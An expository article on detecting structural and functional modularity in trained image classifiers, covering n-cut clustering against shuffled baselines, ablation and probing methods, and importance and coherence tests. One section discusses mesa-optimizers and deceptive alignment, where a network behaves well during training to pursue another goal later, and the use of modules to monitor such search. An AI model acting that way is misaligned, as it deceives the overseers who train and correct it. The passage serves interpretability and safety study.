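# Measuring modularity inside trained neural networks

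## What a module in a trained network is, and why anyone looks for one

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple parts called units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the pixels of an image, each later layer takes its input from the one before it, and the last layer produces the answer. In a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, the natural unit is a channel, meaning one small filter applied across the whole image.

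The weights start out random. Training consists of repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its answers, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Nobody decides what any particular unit will do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

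A network is dense if every unit in a layer can connect to every unit in the next and its designers have not divided it into parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, the designers split some layers into separate blocks and train a router to pick a few blocks for each input. A dense network could spread every job across all of its units, or it could develop parts that do different things even though the training procedure was not designed to produce them.

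### Structure and function

"Parts" can mean two things. A network has structural modularity if its units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections to the rest. It has functional modularity if groups of units or weights each carry out a distinct subtask. In the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) treats these as two components of modularity and argues that modules help people understand a network only if both are present. A network can have one without the other, as a small invented example shows.

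Suppose a network reads two dials and has to report their sum, so settings of 3 and 4 should give 7. It could do this with two groups of units that have no connections between them. Each group reads both dials and computes half the sum, 3.5, and the output unit adds the halves. The wiring is highly modular, but both groups do the same calculation, and neither specialises in one dial.

A network can divide its work perfectly and still have large weights between the two parts. In one such network, units a1 and a2 both copy the left dial, and units b1 and b2 both copy the right dial. In the next layer, unit c gets the left reading from a1 and unit d gets the right reading from b1, each through a weight of 1, and the output adds c and d. But a1 also feeds d through a weight of 5, and a2 feeds d through a weight of −5. Since a1 and a2 always agree, their contributions cancel. If the left dial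 reads 3 and the right dial reads 4, d receives 15 − 15 from a1 and a2 and still holds 4. The inputs from b1 and b2 to c cancel in the same way. An algorithm that grouped units by the size of the weights between them would put a1 and a2 with d, even though a1 and a2 carry the left reading and d carries the right.

Trained networks can show a similar gap without any trick weights. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network out of two groups of 25 units and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but the groups needed to share only about one bit, whether each digit was odd or even. They then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that existed. Q, a standard score of structural modularity, compares the wiring inside groups with what random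 wiring would give. For this network, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which ranges from 0 when the network is fully connected to 0.5 when the two groups are separate.

The groups specialized only weakly in their own digits even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections remained. By three different measures, specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This is a toy network, so the threshold may not hold in larger ones. But fairly strong structural modularity produced little specialization here, even though the set-up favoured specialization in some respects (separate inputs, separable subtasks, very little to communicate).

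Forcing the structure on a network does not reliably help either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability lowered accuracy and left the resulting groups without meaningful roles. It is therefore useful to distinguish a cluster, which is any group of units that a clustering algorithm returns, from a module, which is a group that someone has shown to have its own function.

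### Ablation, probes and activation patching

Showing that a group has a function takes an experiment on the running network, and three kinds recur throughout this research.

Ablation means removing or replacing the activity of chosen units to see what the network can no longer do. Some papers call this a lesion, after the brain injuries that neurologists study. The simplest version sets the activations to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and not a neutral one for a unit whose activation is normally around 10. Alternatives include replacing the activation with the unit's average (mean ablation) or with its value on another input (resample ablation). The choice can determine the result, as in one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), where zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely conflicting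 results for the same neurons.

It also matters which units are zeroed together. In the second dial network, zeroing a1 alone upsets the cancellation, and d receives 4 − 15 = −11. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that a1 helps to read the right dial, though it carries no information about that dial. Zeroing a1 and a2 together avoids this error, because it removes the left reading and preserves the right one.

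A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a probe can work well on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

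Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in an activation, by copying activations from one run into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain it in *PatchLens* with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and word position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in this context. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

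### The need for baselines

None of these measurements means much by itself, because almost any uneven set of weights will cluster somewhat. A few large weights are enough to group the units they connect. Filan therefore compares each trained network with a shuffled baseline, made of copies of the network with the weights in each layer randomly rearranged. Clustering is scored by n-cut, which is low when little weight crosses between clusters. The copies have the same mix of large and small weights as the trained network, so if their n-cut is just as low, training has not arranged the weights into groups that n-cut can detect.

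Functional tests have the same problem. Removing any large enough group of units will usually make a network worse at something. Researchers usually control for this by also removing random groups of the same size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over ten such random sets for every targeted ablation, and describes equal-sized random ablation as common practice.

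The risk with probes is that the probe itself learns the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) deals with this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which the network's activations cannot have encoded in advance. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the arbitrary one. Probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech about as well as probes on a random representation, and only the control task distinguished the two.

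Weight masks also need a check. A mask switches off most of a network's weights to test whether the rest can do a subtask. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the two-digit study, that masking can uncover subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random weights. Before relying on their masks, they confirmed that the masks did substantially better on trained networks.

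A readable explanation of a feature does not guarantee that the network learned that feature in training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined a popular method in which software extracts features from a language model and a second model describes them in words. The descriptions scored similarly whether the first model was trained or had random weights.

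### Reading a network as a program

One reason to look for modules is to understand how a trained network works. Filan contrasts two views of such a network. In the first, its units represent features that people would recognize, such as edges in the early layers, then corners, then parts of objects. In the second, the network is a program in which each layer carries out the next set of instructions, and some activations are bookkeeping, like a counter in ordinary software, and don't correspond to anything in the image.

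Filan leans towards the program view, and modularity matters more on that view. A programmer can understand one subroutine of a well-organized program without keeping the rest in mind, but in a program without such divisions, understanding any line requires understanding a large fraction of the others. Networks can have trillions of weights, too many to examine one at a time. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while whole layers are too coarse to serve as subroutines. Groups of units between those sizes are a natural candidate, if they exist. Filan calls some form of modularity a seeming prerequisite for the whole approach, so its absence would be a serious problem.

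### Learned search and unintended goals

The other reason to look for modules is safety. Some programs work by search, which means they generate possible actions or plans, compare them, and pick one. Chess engines do this because someone wrote the search procedure. Learned search is the same kind of process inside a network, produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that runs an optimization process. To qualify, the network must search through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search.

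Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment contains N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. Spending f(x) of it gives the network the ability to do an amount x of search for itself, whenever it runs. The remainder goes into ready-made habits, spread across all N situations. Each situation then benefits from

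(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the habits become less refined but the search does not, so varied environments favour search. Other factors favour habits. Simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, a penalty on running time favours ready-made habits, and training by small steps may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. The model's assumptions are rough, as the paper says, and the model is evidence of a tendency at most.

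The danger is that training selects for good results regardless of the objective that produces them. In an example from the same paper, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn identical rewards, so nobody can tell which objective the agent has learned until it meets a blue door. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a capable network behaves well during training as a means to some other end, then behaves differently later.

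Something like the red-door mix-up happens in practice. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but that remedy requires knowing which confusion to look for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any learning system and requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

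More training doesn't necessarily remove the old goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek an object of a particular colour and shape, then retrained copies on a different object. When given pairs of objects outside their training, the agents had fairly consistent preferences, and features of the first target still had some influence on the retrained agents' choices.

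However, goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization are separate claims. An agent that runs right might be comparing routes to the far wall, or it might just have a habit of moving right. Its behaviour could look the same in both cases for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so telling the two cases apart requires looking inside the network.

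Modules could help with that in two ways. They might confine a learned search process to a known group of units with few connections to the rest of the network, so that engineers could monitor what passes in and out, or disable the group. Or they might expose the search process by showing where the network represents its plans or its goal, so that someone could read them. Confinement requires much more, because the whole search has to run inside the module. Exposure could succeed even if the search runs through the entire network, as long as the goal can be read somewhere. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early reason not to assume confinement, since they define a mesa-optimizer as the network itself carrying out an optimization process, not a smaller agent that has emerged within it.

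## Clustering the weight graphs of image classifiers

The most direct way to look for structural modularity is to treat a trained network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines of different strengths, and run an algorithm that finds groups in graphs. Such algorithms existed long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Most of them assume that members of a group connect mainly to each other, but units in the same layer of a network have no connections to each other.

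Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, got around this by discarding all weights below a threshold and then grouping the units in each layer by how similar their connections to the neighbouring layers were. To test the method, they merged data generated by three separate small networks and trained one larger network on it. The method split the larger network into three independent parts. It still worked almost perfectly with as many as seven random links added between the three source networks, but broke down with eight or more.

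They also trained 300 networks in each of nine settings and compared a modularity score with the error on new data. In eight settings the more modular networks made smaller errors, with correlations as strong as −0.61. But the data in those experiments consisted of independent parts, and the correlation vanished when the parts' inputs depended strongly on each other. It was only −0.028 for networks trained on real statistics about Japanese municipalities. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), added a way to find which inputs and outputs each group handles, and again recovered three parts from three-part data.

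So clustering can recover a division that the data more or less force on a network. Daniel Filan points out that this line of work did not check whether trained networks are more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights shuffled. He, Stephen Casper, Shlomi Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell made both comparisons in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which replaced a 2020 paper by all of them except Casper.

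### From a network to a graph

Each unit is a point in the graph. For fully connected networks, the points include the input pixels and the output units. An undirected line joins two units if they are in adjacent layers and the weight between them is not zero. The strength of the line is the absolute value of the weight, so weights of 3 and −3 count the same.

In a convolutional network the points are channels. A small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, connects each pair of channels in adjacent layers, and the strength of the line between them is the sum of the absolute values in that grid (its L1 norm). Using the square root of the sum of squares instead gave similar results. The graph leaves out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

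The degree of a unit is the total strength of its lines. The volume of a group, written vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the lines that run from the group to the rest of the graph. If an algorithm divides the units into k clusters X₁ to Xₖ, then

n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ).

Each term in the n-cut is the chance that a random walker leaves one cluster in a single step. The walker starts at a unit in that cluster, chosen in proportion to its degree, and moves along one of the unit's lines, chosen in proportion to its strength. The n-cut adds up these chances for all k clusters, so dividing it by k gives their average.

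In a graph with no structure, where a random walker's step lands does not depend on where it began. The walker lands in a given cluster with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the total volume, and leaves it with a probability of one minus that share. The n-cut is the sum of these leaving probabilities over all k clusters. Since the shares add up to one, it equals k − 1 whatever the sizes of the clusters. The team used 12 clusters in most experiments, so the reference value is 11.

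Untrained networks come close to this. The small convolutional networks in the study started with n-cuts of 10.90 to 10.95, and the fully connected ones with 10.2 to 10.4. However, a deeper convolutional network of a type called VGG started at 8.45 to 8.63, although its weights were just as random. Depth is the likely reason. A unit in the middle of a deep network has roughly half its connection strength on each side. If two adjacent layers are divided at random into two clusters, a step from either cluster stays within the two layers half the time, and half of those steps stay in the same cluster, so the chance of leaving the cluster is 0.75. Twelve such clusters, spread over six pairs of layers, would have an n-cut of 12 × 0.75 = 9 without any learning. Raw n-cuts from networks of different depths are therefore not comparable.

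### Finding the clusters

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is intractable for large graphs, so the team used a standard approximation called spectral clustering. A network with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the method. Its straight connections (input 1 to output 1, input 2 to output 2) each have weight 4, and its crossed connections each have weight 1.

The algorithm starts from A, the matrix of line strengths between every pair of units, and D, a matrix with the units' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It computes the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), and then its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every unit, and multiplying it by the Laplacian only rescales these numbers, by a factor called the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected units tend to have similar numbers.

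In the small network, the lowest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives all four units the same number, so it doesn't divide them. The next eigenvalue is 0.4. Its eigenvector gives +1 to input 1 and output 1, and −1 to input 2 and output 2, so it separates the two straight pairs.

To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, which give each unit k coordinates. It then groups nearby units with k-means, which alternates between assigning each unit to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average position of its units.

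In the resulting division, every unit has degree 5, so each pair has a volume of 10. The two crossed connections have a total strength of 2. The n-cut is therefore 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4, compared with a reference value of 1 for two clusters.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

A network is absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with its own shuffled baseline. A network can be absolutely clusterable without being relatively clusterable, because a very uneven mix of weights may have a low n-cut however the weights are shuffled.

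There are six ways to assign the weights 4, 4, 1 and 1 to the small network's four connections. In two of them, the large weights connect separate pairs of units, and the n-cut is 0.4. In the other four, the large weights share an input or an output, and the best division into two clusters has an n-cut of about 1.10. The original network has one of the two most clusterable arrangements, but a random arrangement would do equally well a third of the time, so this would be weak evidence that training had organized the weights.

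Real networks have too many possible weight arrangements to list, so the team shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled copy. From these copies they estimated a p-value, the probability that a random shuffle would score as low as the trained network. With 50 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, even if the trained network scores lower than every copy.

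### Results for fully connected networks

The main test networks had four hidden layers of 256 units each. Each network learned to classify either MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. The team trained the networks for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while pruning them, which means permanently setting small weights to zero, until 90% of the weights were zero. They measured the n-cut before and after pruning, in five networks per condition.

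The conditions differed in how they discouraged the networks from fitting the training examples too closely. Dropout switches off a random half of the units at each training step. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularization penalizes the sum of their squares. All the networks reached about 98% accuracy on digits and 87–89% on clothing.

Dropout increased both absolute and relative clusterability. Pruning increased absolute clusterability. The L1 and L2 penalties lowered the n-cut before pruning but not after it, and reduced relative clusterability. Networks trained without either penalty were reliably more clusterable than all their shuffles. Networks became more clusterable during training, except those with L1 and pruning.

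The choice of 12 clusters is arbitrary, so the team repeated part of the experiment with other numbers, this time using ten pruned networks per condition and 320 shuffles of each. For MNIST the averages were:

| Clusters | Dropout | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | yes | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | no | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
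| 4 | yes | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | no | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | yes | 4.222 | 4.712 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | no | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | yes | 6.688 | 7.421 | 10 of 10 |

The effect disappears with two clusters, and the result was the same on Fashion-MNIST. With two clusters, even the shuffled networks score far below the reference value of 1, probably because the lowest-scoring split of a layered network is between early and late layers, which requires no learned structure.

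The table also shows that the effect is small. With ten clusters and dropout, the trained networks are more than 20 standard deviations below their shuffles, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the walker's average chance of leaving a cluster is 67% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled ones. Without dropout, the figures are 71% and 74%. Most of the connection strength still runs between clusters, so they are not close to being separate parts.

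Pruning may leave a pattern of connections that is clusterable whatever the values of the surviving weights. To test this, the team made a second kind of shuffle that rearranges only the non-zero weights and so keeps the pattern. In the pruned networks they examined, these copies were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles, especially with dropout, so the pattern explains part of the effect. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than either kind of copy.

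### Does clusterability follow the structure of the task?

If a network splits its work into parts, training it on tasks with separable parts should make it more clusterable. The team built several datasets to test this, and the results don't fit any simple theory.

The "halves" datasets put two narrowed images side by side. In one version, both images have the same class, and the network has to identify that class. In the other, the two classes are chosen at random and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum, so an 8 next to a 5 gives 3. A network that has to add should benefit from processing the two halves separately. Networks trained on the addition task had more relative clusterability than those trained on matching images, but not more absolute clusterability.

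Another task had two numbers, x and y, as inputs and 512 polynomials in x and y as outputs. The polynomials were all built from the same few terms, such as x² and x²y, so a network could compute each term once and combine the results. Pruned networks trained without an L1 or L2 penalty had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles, a larger gap than those on MNIST. Pruned networks trained with either penalty were also more clusterable than all their shuffles, contrary to what the image results would suggest.

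A third experiment mixed images of digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If clusters specialized in kinds of input, training on the mixture should produce lower n-cuts than training on either kind alone, but it did not. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 7.36 for lines, 8.88 for digits and 7.96 for the mixture.

The most informative datasets consisted of noise. The team trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, too many for the networks to memorize. Training did not change the networks' n-cuts, which after pruning were no lower than those of their shuffled versions. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference. So the training procedure does not automatically produce clusters.

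Then the team cut the dataset to 3,000 random images and trained for longer. The networks without dropout memorized all the labels, and all ten became more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15 for the shuffles. Dropout made memorizing harder. The networks trained with it averaged only 21% accuracy on the training images, and six of the ten passed the test.

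Clusterability therefore seems to come from fitting data of any kind, which weakens the case for treating the clusters as meaningful parts. Networks that memorized random labels on random pixels were about as clusterable as networks trained without dropout to classify digits, even though the random task involves no natural subtasks, such as detecting edges or shapes.

### Results for convolutional networks

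Results for convolutional networks were less consistent. The small ones had three convolutional layers of 64 channels and were trained to classify the same images of digits and clothing. Nearly all of them had lower n-cuts than before training. Pruning did not improve their relative clusterability, and L1 regularization improved only their absolute clusterability. L2 regularization, which had reduced relative clusterability in the fully connected networks, improved both kinds here, but only before pruning.

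The team adapted the halves idea to these networks by stacking two images in separate input channels, like the colour channels of a photograph. Networks that had to add the two classes were somewhat more clusterable, in both senses, than networks that saw two images of the same class.

The larger VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the trained networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The exceptions were trained with both pruning and dropout, with or without L2 regularization. Without pruning, training did not bring the n-cut below its starting value. Dropout is common in training such networks, as Filan notes, but pruning is not, so the network trained in the usual way showed no sign of learned clusters.

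Finally, the team examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Two were VGG networks, three were from the ResNet family and one was Inception-V3. All six were relatively clusterable when compared with 100 shuffles each. This is the study's best evidence that clusterability occurs in networks people use, since nobody had trained these six with clustering in mind. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, to which several of the researchers belonged, featured the result prominently in its announcement of the paper (CHAI, 2021).

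It is hard to say why the ImageNet networks passed and most of the CIFAR-10 networks failed. The two groups differ in size, data and training method, and the study has only one trained copy of each ImageNet network. A slight departure from randomness is also easier to detect with a shuffle test in a larger network, because it has more weights.

### Weak points of the measure

The graph leaves out much of what determines a network's behaviour. It omits the signs of the weights, so two large connections that cancel each other count as strong links, as in the dial network with weights of 5 and −5. It omits biases, the constants that units add to their sums, which can keep a unit switched off. It also omits the data, so the weights from a pixel that is black in every image count in full even though the pixel passes nothing on.

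The n-cut can also be low when most of the network is undivided. Some networks trained with L2 regularization had n-cuts near zero, apparently because small groups of units had lost almost all connection to the rest. A walker in such a group rarely leaves it. If eleven of the twelve clusters are small isolated groups and the last contains everything else, every term in the sum is small. The team retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but it means the published L2 results exclude some networks because of their scores.

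Shuffling destroys groups, but it can also change how connection strength is distributed among units. In a trained network, some units may have strong connections throughout while others have only very weak ones. Shuffling largely evens out these differences, because all the units in a layer then draw their weights from the same pool. (In a very small network, it can instead create differences. All the units in the two-input example had degree 5 before shuffling, but the four less clusterable arrangements each contain one unit of degree 8 and one of degree 2.) Part of the gap between a network and its shuffles could therefore reflect how strength is distributed among units rather than which units connect to which. The shuffle of non-zero weights partly controls for this, because it preserves the number of connections each unit has. A stricter baseline would also preserve each unit's total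 strength.

A more basic problem is that different graphs can describe the same function. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it can change the clustering. Suppose the unit has one incoming connection of strength 3 from group A and one outgoing connection of strength 3 to group B, so it is connected equally to both. After the rescaling, the strengths are 30 and 0.3, so the unit clearly belongs to A and only the 0.3 connection crosses between the groups.

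### Training networks to be clusterable

The rescaling problem becomes serious when a network is trained to have a low n-cut, because training can lower the score through rescaling alone. The team ran into this when they tried to promote clusterability by adding a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the training objective. Low eigenvalues mean that the graph is easy to divide, and each weight's effect on them can be calculated. To prevent training from lowering the penalty through rescaling alone, the team rescaled each hidden unit after every training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size.

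Computing eigenvalues takes a lot of computation, so they tested the penalty only on small networks, with three hidden layers of 64 units and digit images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Among pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions rose from four to seven out of ten. Accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

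The two senses of clusterability need separate names because they can give different results, as they did for the unpruned networks. The penalty reduced the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled copies of the penalized networks averaged 8.14. The penalty had changed the mix of large and small weights so much that shuffling them usually made the network more clusterable.

Another method needs less computation and changes the weights only once, before training. The team randomly assigned each hidden unit one of ten labels, then multiplied the weights between units with different labels by 0.6 and the weights between units with the same label by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. They then trained the networks as usual. Fully connected networks ended up more clusterable in both senses, particularly with pruning, and lost no accuracy. A milder version had much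 less effect on convolutional networks.

These results come from image classifiers with at most a few dozen layers, and the method does not carry over easily to language models. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention layers to move information between them. Filan writes that it is not obvious how to turn an attention layer into a weighted graph, or how to represent computation over many tokens without copying the layers for each one. Single units may also be the wrong points for the graph, since combinations of units sometimes correspond more closely to recognizable features. A later study, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), avoided part of the problem by adapting the method to one trained layer at a time, and found that the resulting clusters were still enmeshed with each other.

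## Testing whether weight clusters do anything in particular

N-cut measures connections between units, so a low value doesn't establish that the units in a cluster work together on anything. The six researchers who measured clusterability examined this question in a companion study, *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper et al., 2021). They removed clusters from trained image classifiers, generated images that excite those clusters, and compared the results with those for random groups of units. In a 2022 revision, they replaced the word "modularity" with "local specialization", which means functional modularity with subtasks that people can understand.

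### Importance and coherence

A person normally has to judge whether a group has an understandable subtask, which is too slow for networks with hundreds of groups. The team wanted a test that software could run unaided, so they started from an idealized modular network in which every subtask is necessary for good performance, only one group carries out each subtask, and no group carries out more than one. Removing any group from this network would lower its accuracy, a property the team called importance. The units in a group would also tend to respond to the same input features, because they all serve one subtask. The team called this property coherence.

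Real networks can differ from this ideal in ways that make the test misleading. If two groups carry out the same subtask, removing either one alone may leave performance unchanged, so both will look unimportant. A group can also be coherent only because its units are near copies of each other.

To measure importance, the team set all the weights into and out of a group to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell on test images. They measured coherence in three ways. One of these, the class range, uses the same ablation and is the largest drop in accuracy on any class minus the smallest. If accuracy falls most on cats, by 30 percentage points, and least on trucks, by 2, the group's class range is 28. A large range suggests that the group helps to recognize particular classes.

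The other two measures rely on feature visualization, in which software repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to excite chosen units as strongly as possible. The visualization score is the total activity that the finished image produces in the group, measured before the ReLUs and ignoring signs. If one image can excite a whole group strongly, the group's units probably respond to related features. The team also calculated the entropy of the network's output for the finished image. Low entropy means that the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, which would link the group to that class.

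### From clusters to comparisons

The team built two graphs of each network. One used the sizes of the weights, as in the clusterability study, so building it didn't require data or running the network. For networks with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activity, the team multiplied the weights by the same scaling factor.

The other graph used activations. Take two units and rank a set of images by how strongly each image drives the first unit, then rank the same images by how strongly they drive the second. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. The team squared it, so correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 both give a line of strength 0.64. This graph is denser than the weight graph, because it can join units that have no direct connection. (Correlation is only one of several ways to compare what units do.)

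They ran spectral clustering on each graph in two ways: on the whole network, and layer by layer, using only each layer and its neighbours. Whole-network clustering used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. Layer-by-layer clustering used as many clusters in each layer as whole-network clustering had produced there.

A cluster found in the whole network can span several layers, and units at different depths serve different functions. The team therefore split every cluster by layer and tested each piece separately. For each piece, they ran the same test on 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They skipped pieces that had only one unit or included every unit in their layer.

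The small networks were fully connected and convolutional classifiers of handwritten digits. The middle-sized one was a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and L2 regularization. The team trained five copies of each. They also tested single copies of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

An invented example shows how the team summarized the results. Suppose a layer contains three clusters of equal size. Removing a random group of that size lowers accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, and by 2 on average. Removing cluster A lowers it by 6 points, while removing B or C doesn't change it.

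The Fisher statistic uses only ranks. Each cluster takes one of 20 places among itself and its 19 random groups, and each place has a percentile p. First place has p = 0.025, second place has 0.075, and so on down to 0.975 for last place. For n clusters, the statistic is

Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A first place contributes 3.69 and a last place 0.03. If all 20 places are equally likely, the average is 0.98, so values above 0.98 mean clusters rank near the top unusually often. In the example, A comes first and B and C come last, which gives (3.69 + 0.03 + 0.03) / 3 = 1.25.

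If the clusters are no different from random groups, the statistic multiplied by 2n follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value. With three clusters, chance alone would produce a statistic of 1.25 or more about 28% of the time. With 150 clusters in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.002. The team combined the p-values of the five copies of each network and then corrected for the large number of tests.

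The effect measure uses the size of the loss. If removing a cluster costs x, and removing a random group costs μ on average, the cluster scores

2x / (x + μ),

and the team averaged these scores over all clusters. A score of 1 means that the cluster costs as much as an average random group. In the example, A scores 12/8 = 1.5 and B and C score 0, so the effect measure is 0.5.

The two summaries conflict here. The Fisher statistic is above its reference value because one cluster in three beats all its random groups, while the effect measure is below 1 because the other two do nothing. Hod and colleagues count such a case as a positive result because the method has found some specialized groups, even if the typical group isn't specialized. That standard is reasonable for a search tool, but showing that a network divides into modules requires stronger evidence.

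Both summaries have a built-in bias. A first place raises the Fisher statistic much more than a last place lowers it, so the statistic rises whenever clusters are more extreme than random groups in both directions. If half the clusters came first and half came last, it would be 1.86.

The effect measure is biased downwards because a cluster can't score more than 2, however much it matters. Suppose half of all random groups cause a loss of 4 points and half cause no loss, so μ is 2. Clusters with the same mix of losses would average (8/6 + 0) / 2 = 0.67, even though they matter just as much as random groups. An effect somewhat below 1 is therefore weak evidence that clusters matter less than random groups, and an effect above 1 understates how much more they matter.

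### Results for importance

Each cell in this table gives the Fisher statistic for accuracy lost, then the effect measure. The team did not report ablations of VGG-19.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 / 1.123 | 2.05 / 1.061 | 1.46 / 0.883 | 1.69 / 0.929 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 / 0.837 | 1.10 / 0.814 | 1.73 / 1.078 | 1.46 / 0.939 |
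| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.682 | 1.15 / 0.808 | 1.40 / 0.926 | 1.56 / 0.956 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.205 | 2.15 / 1.168 | 1.89 / 1.129 | 1.66 / 1.063 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.926 | 1.29 / 0.971 | 1.30 / 0.979 | 1.31 / 0.983 |

The Fisher statistic is significantly above 0.98 in 19 of the 20 cells. The exception is layer-by-layer weight clustering in the small convolutional networks. So in nearly every case, some clusters matter more than random groups of the same size and depth.

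The effect measure is much less favourable. It exceeds 1 in seven cells, but by more than two standard errors in only five. Four of these belong to VGG-16, which gives the strongest results in the study. VGG-16's effect measure with whole-network weight clustering is 1.205. If every cluster had that score, removing one would reduce accuracy about 50% more than removing an average random group.

The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are closer to the invented example. Their Fisher statistic of 1.50 is far too high to be due to chance, but their effect measure is 0.682. A minority of clusters matter a great deal, and many of the rest apparently matter little. The effect measure may be below 1 partly because of its bias.

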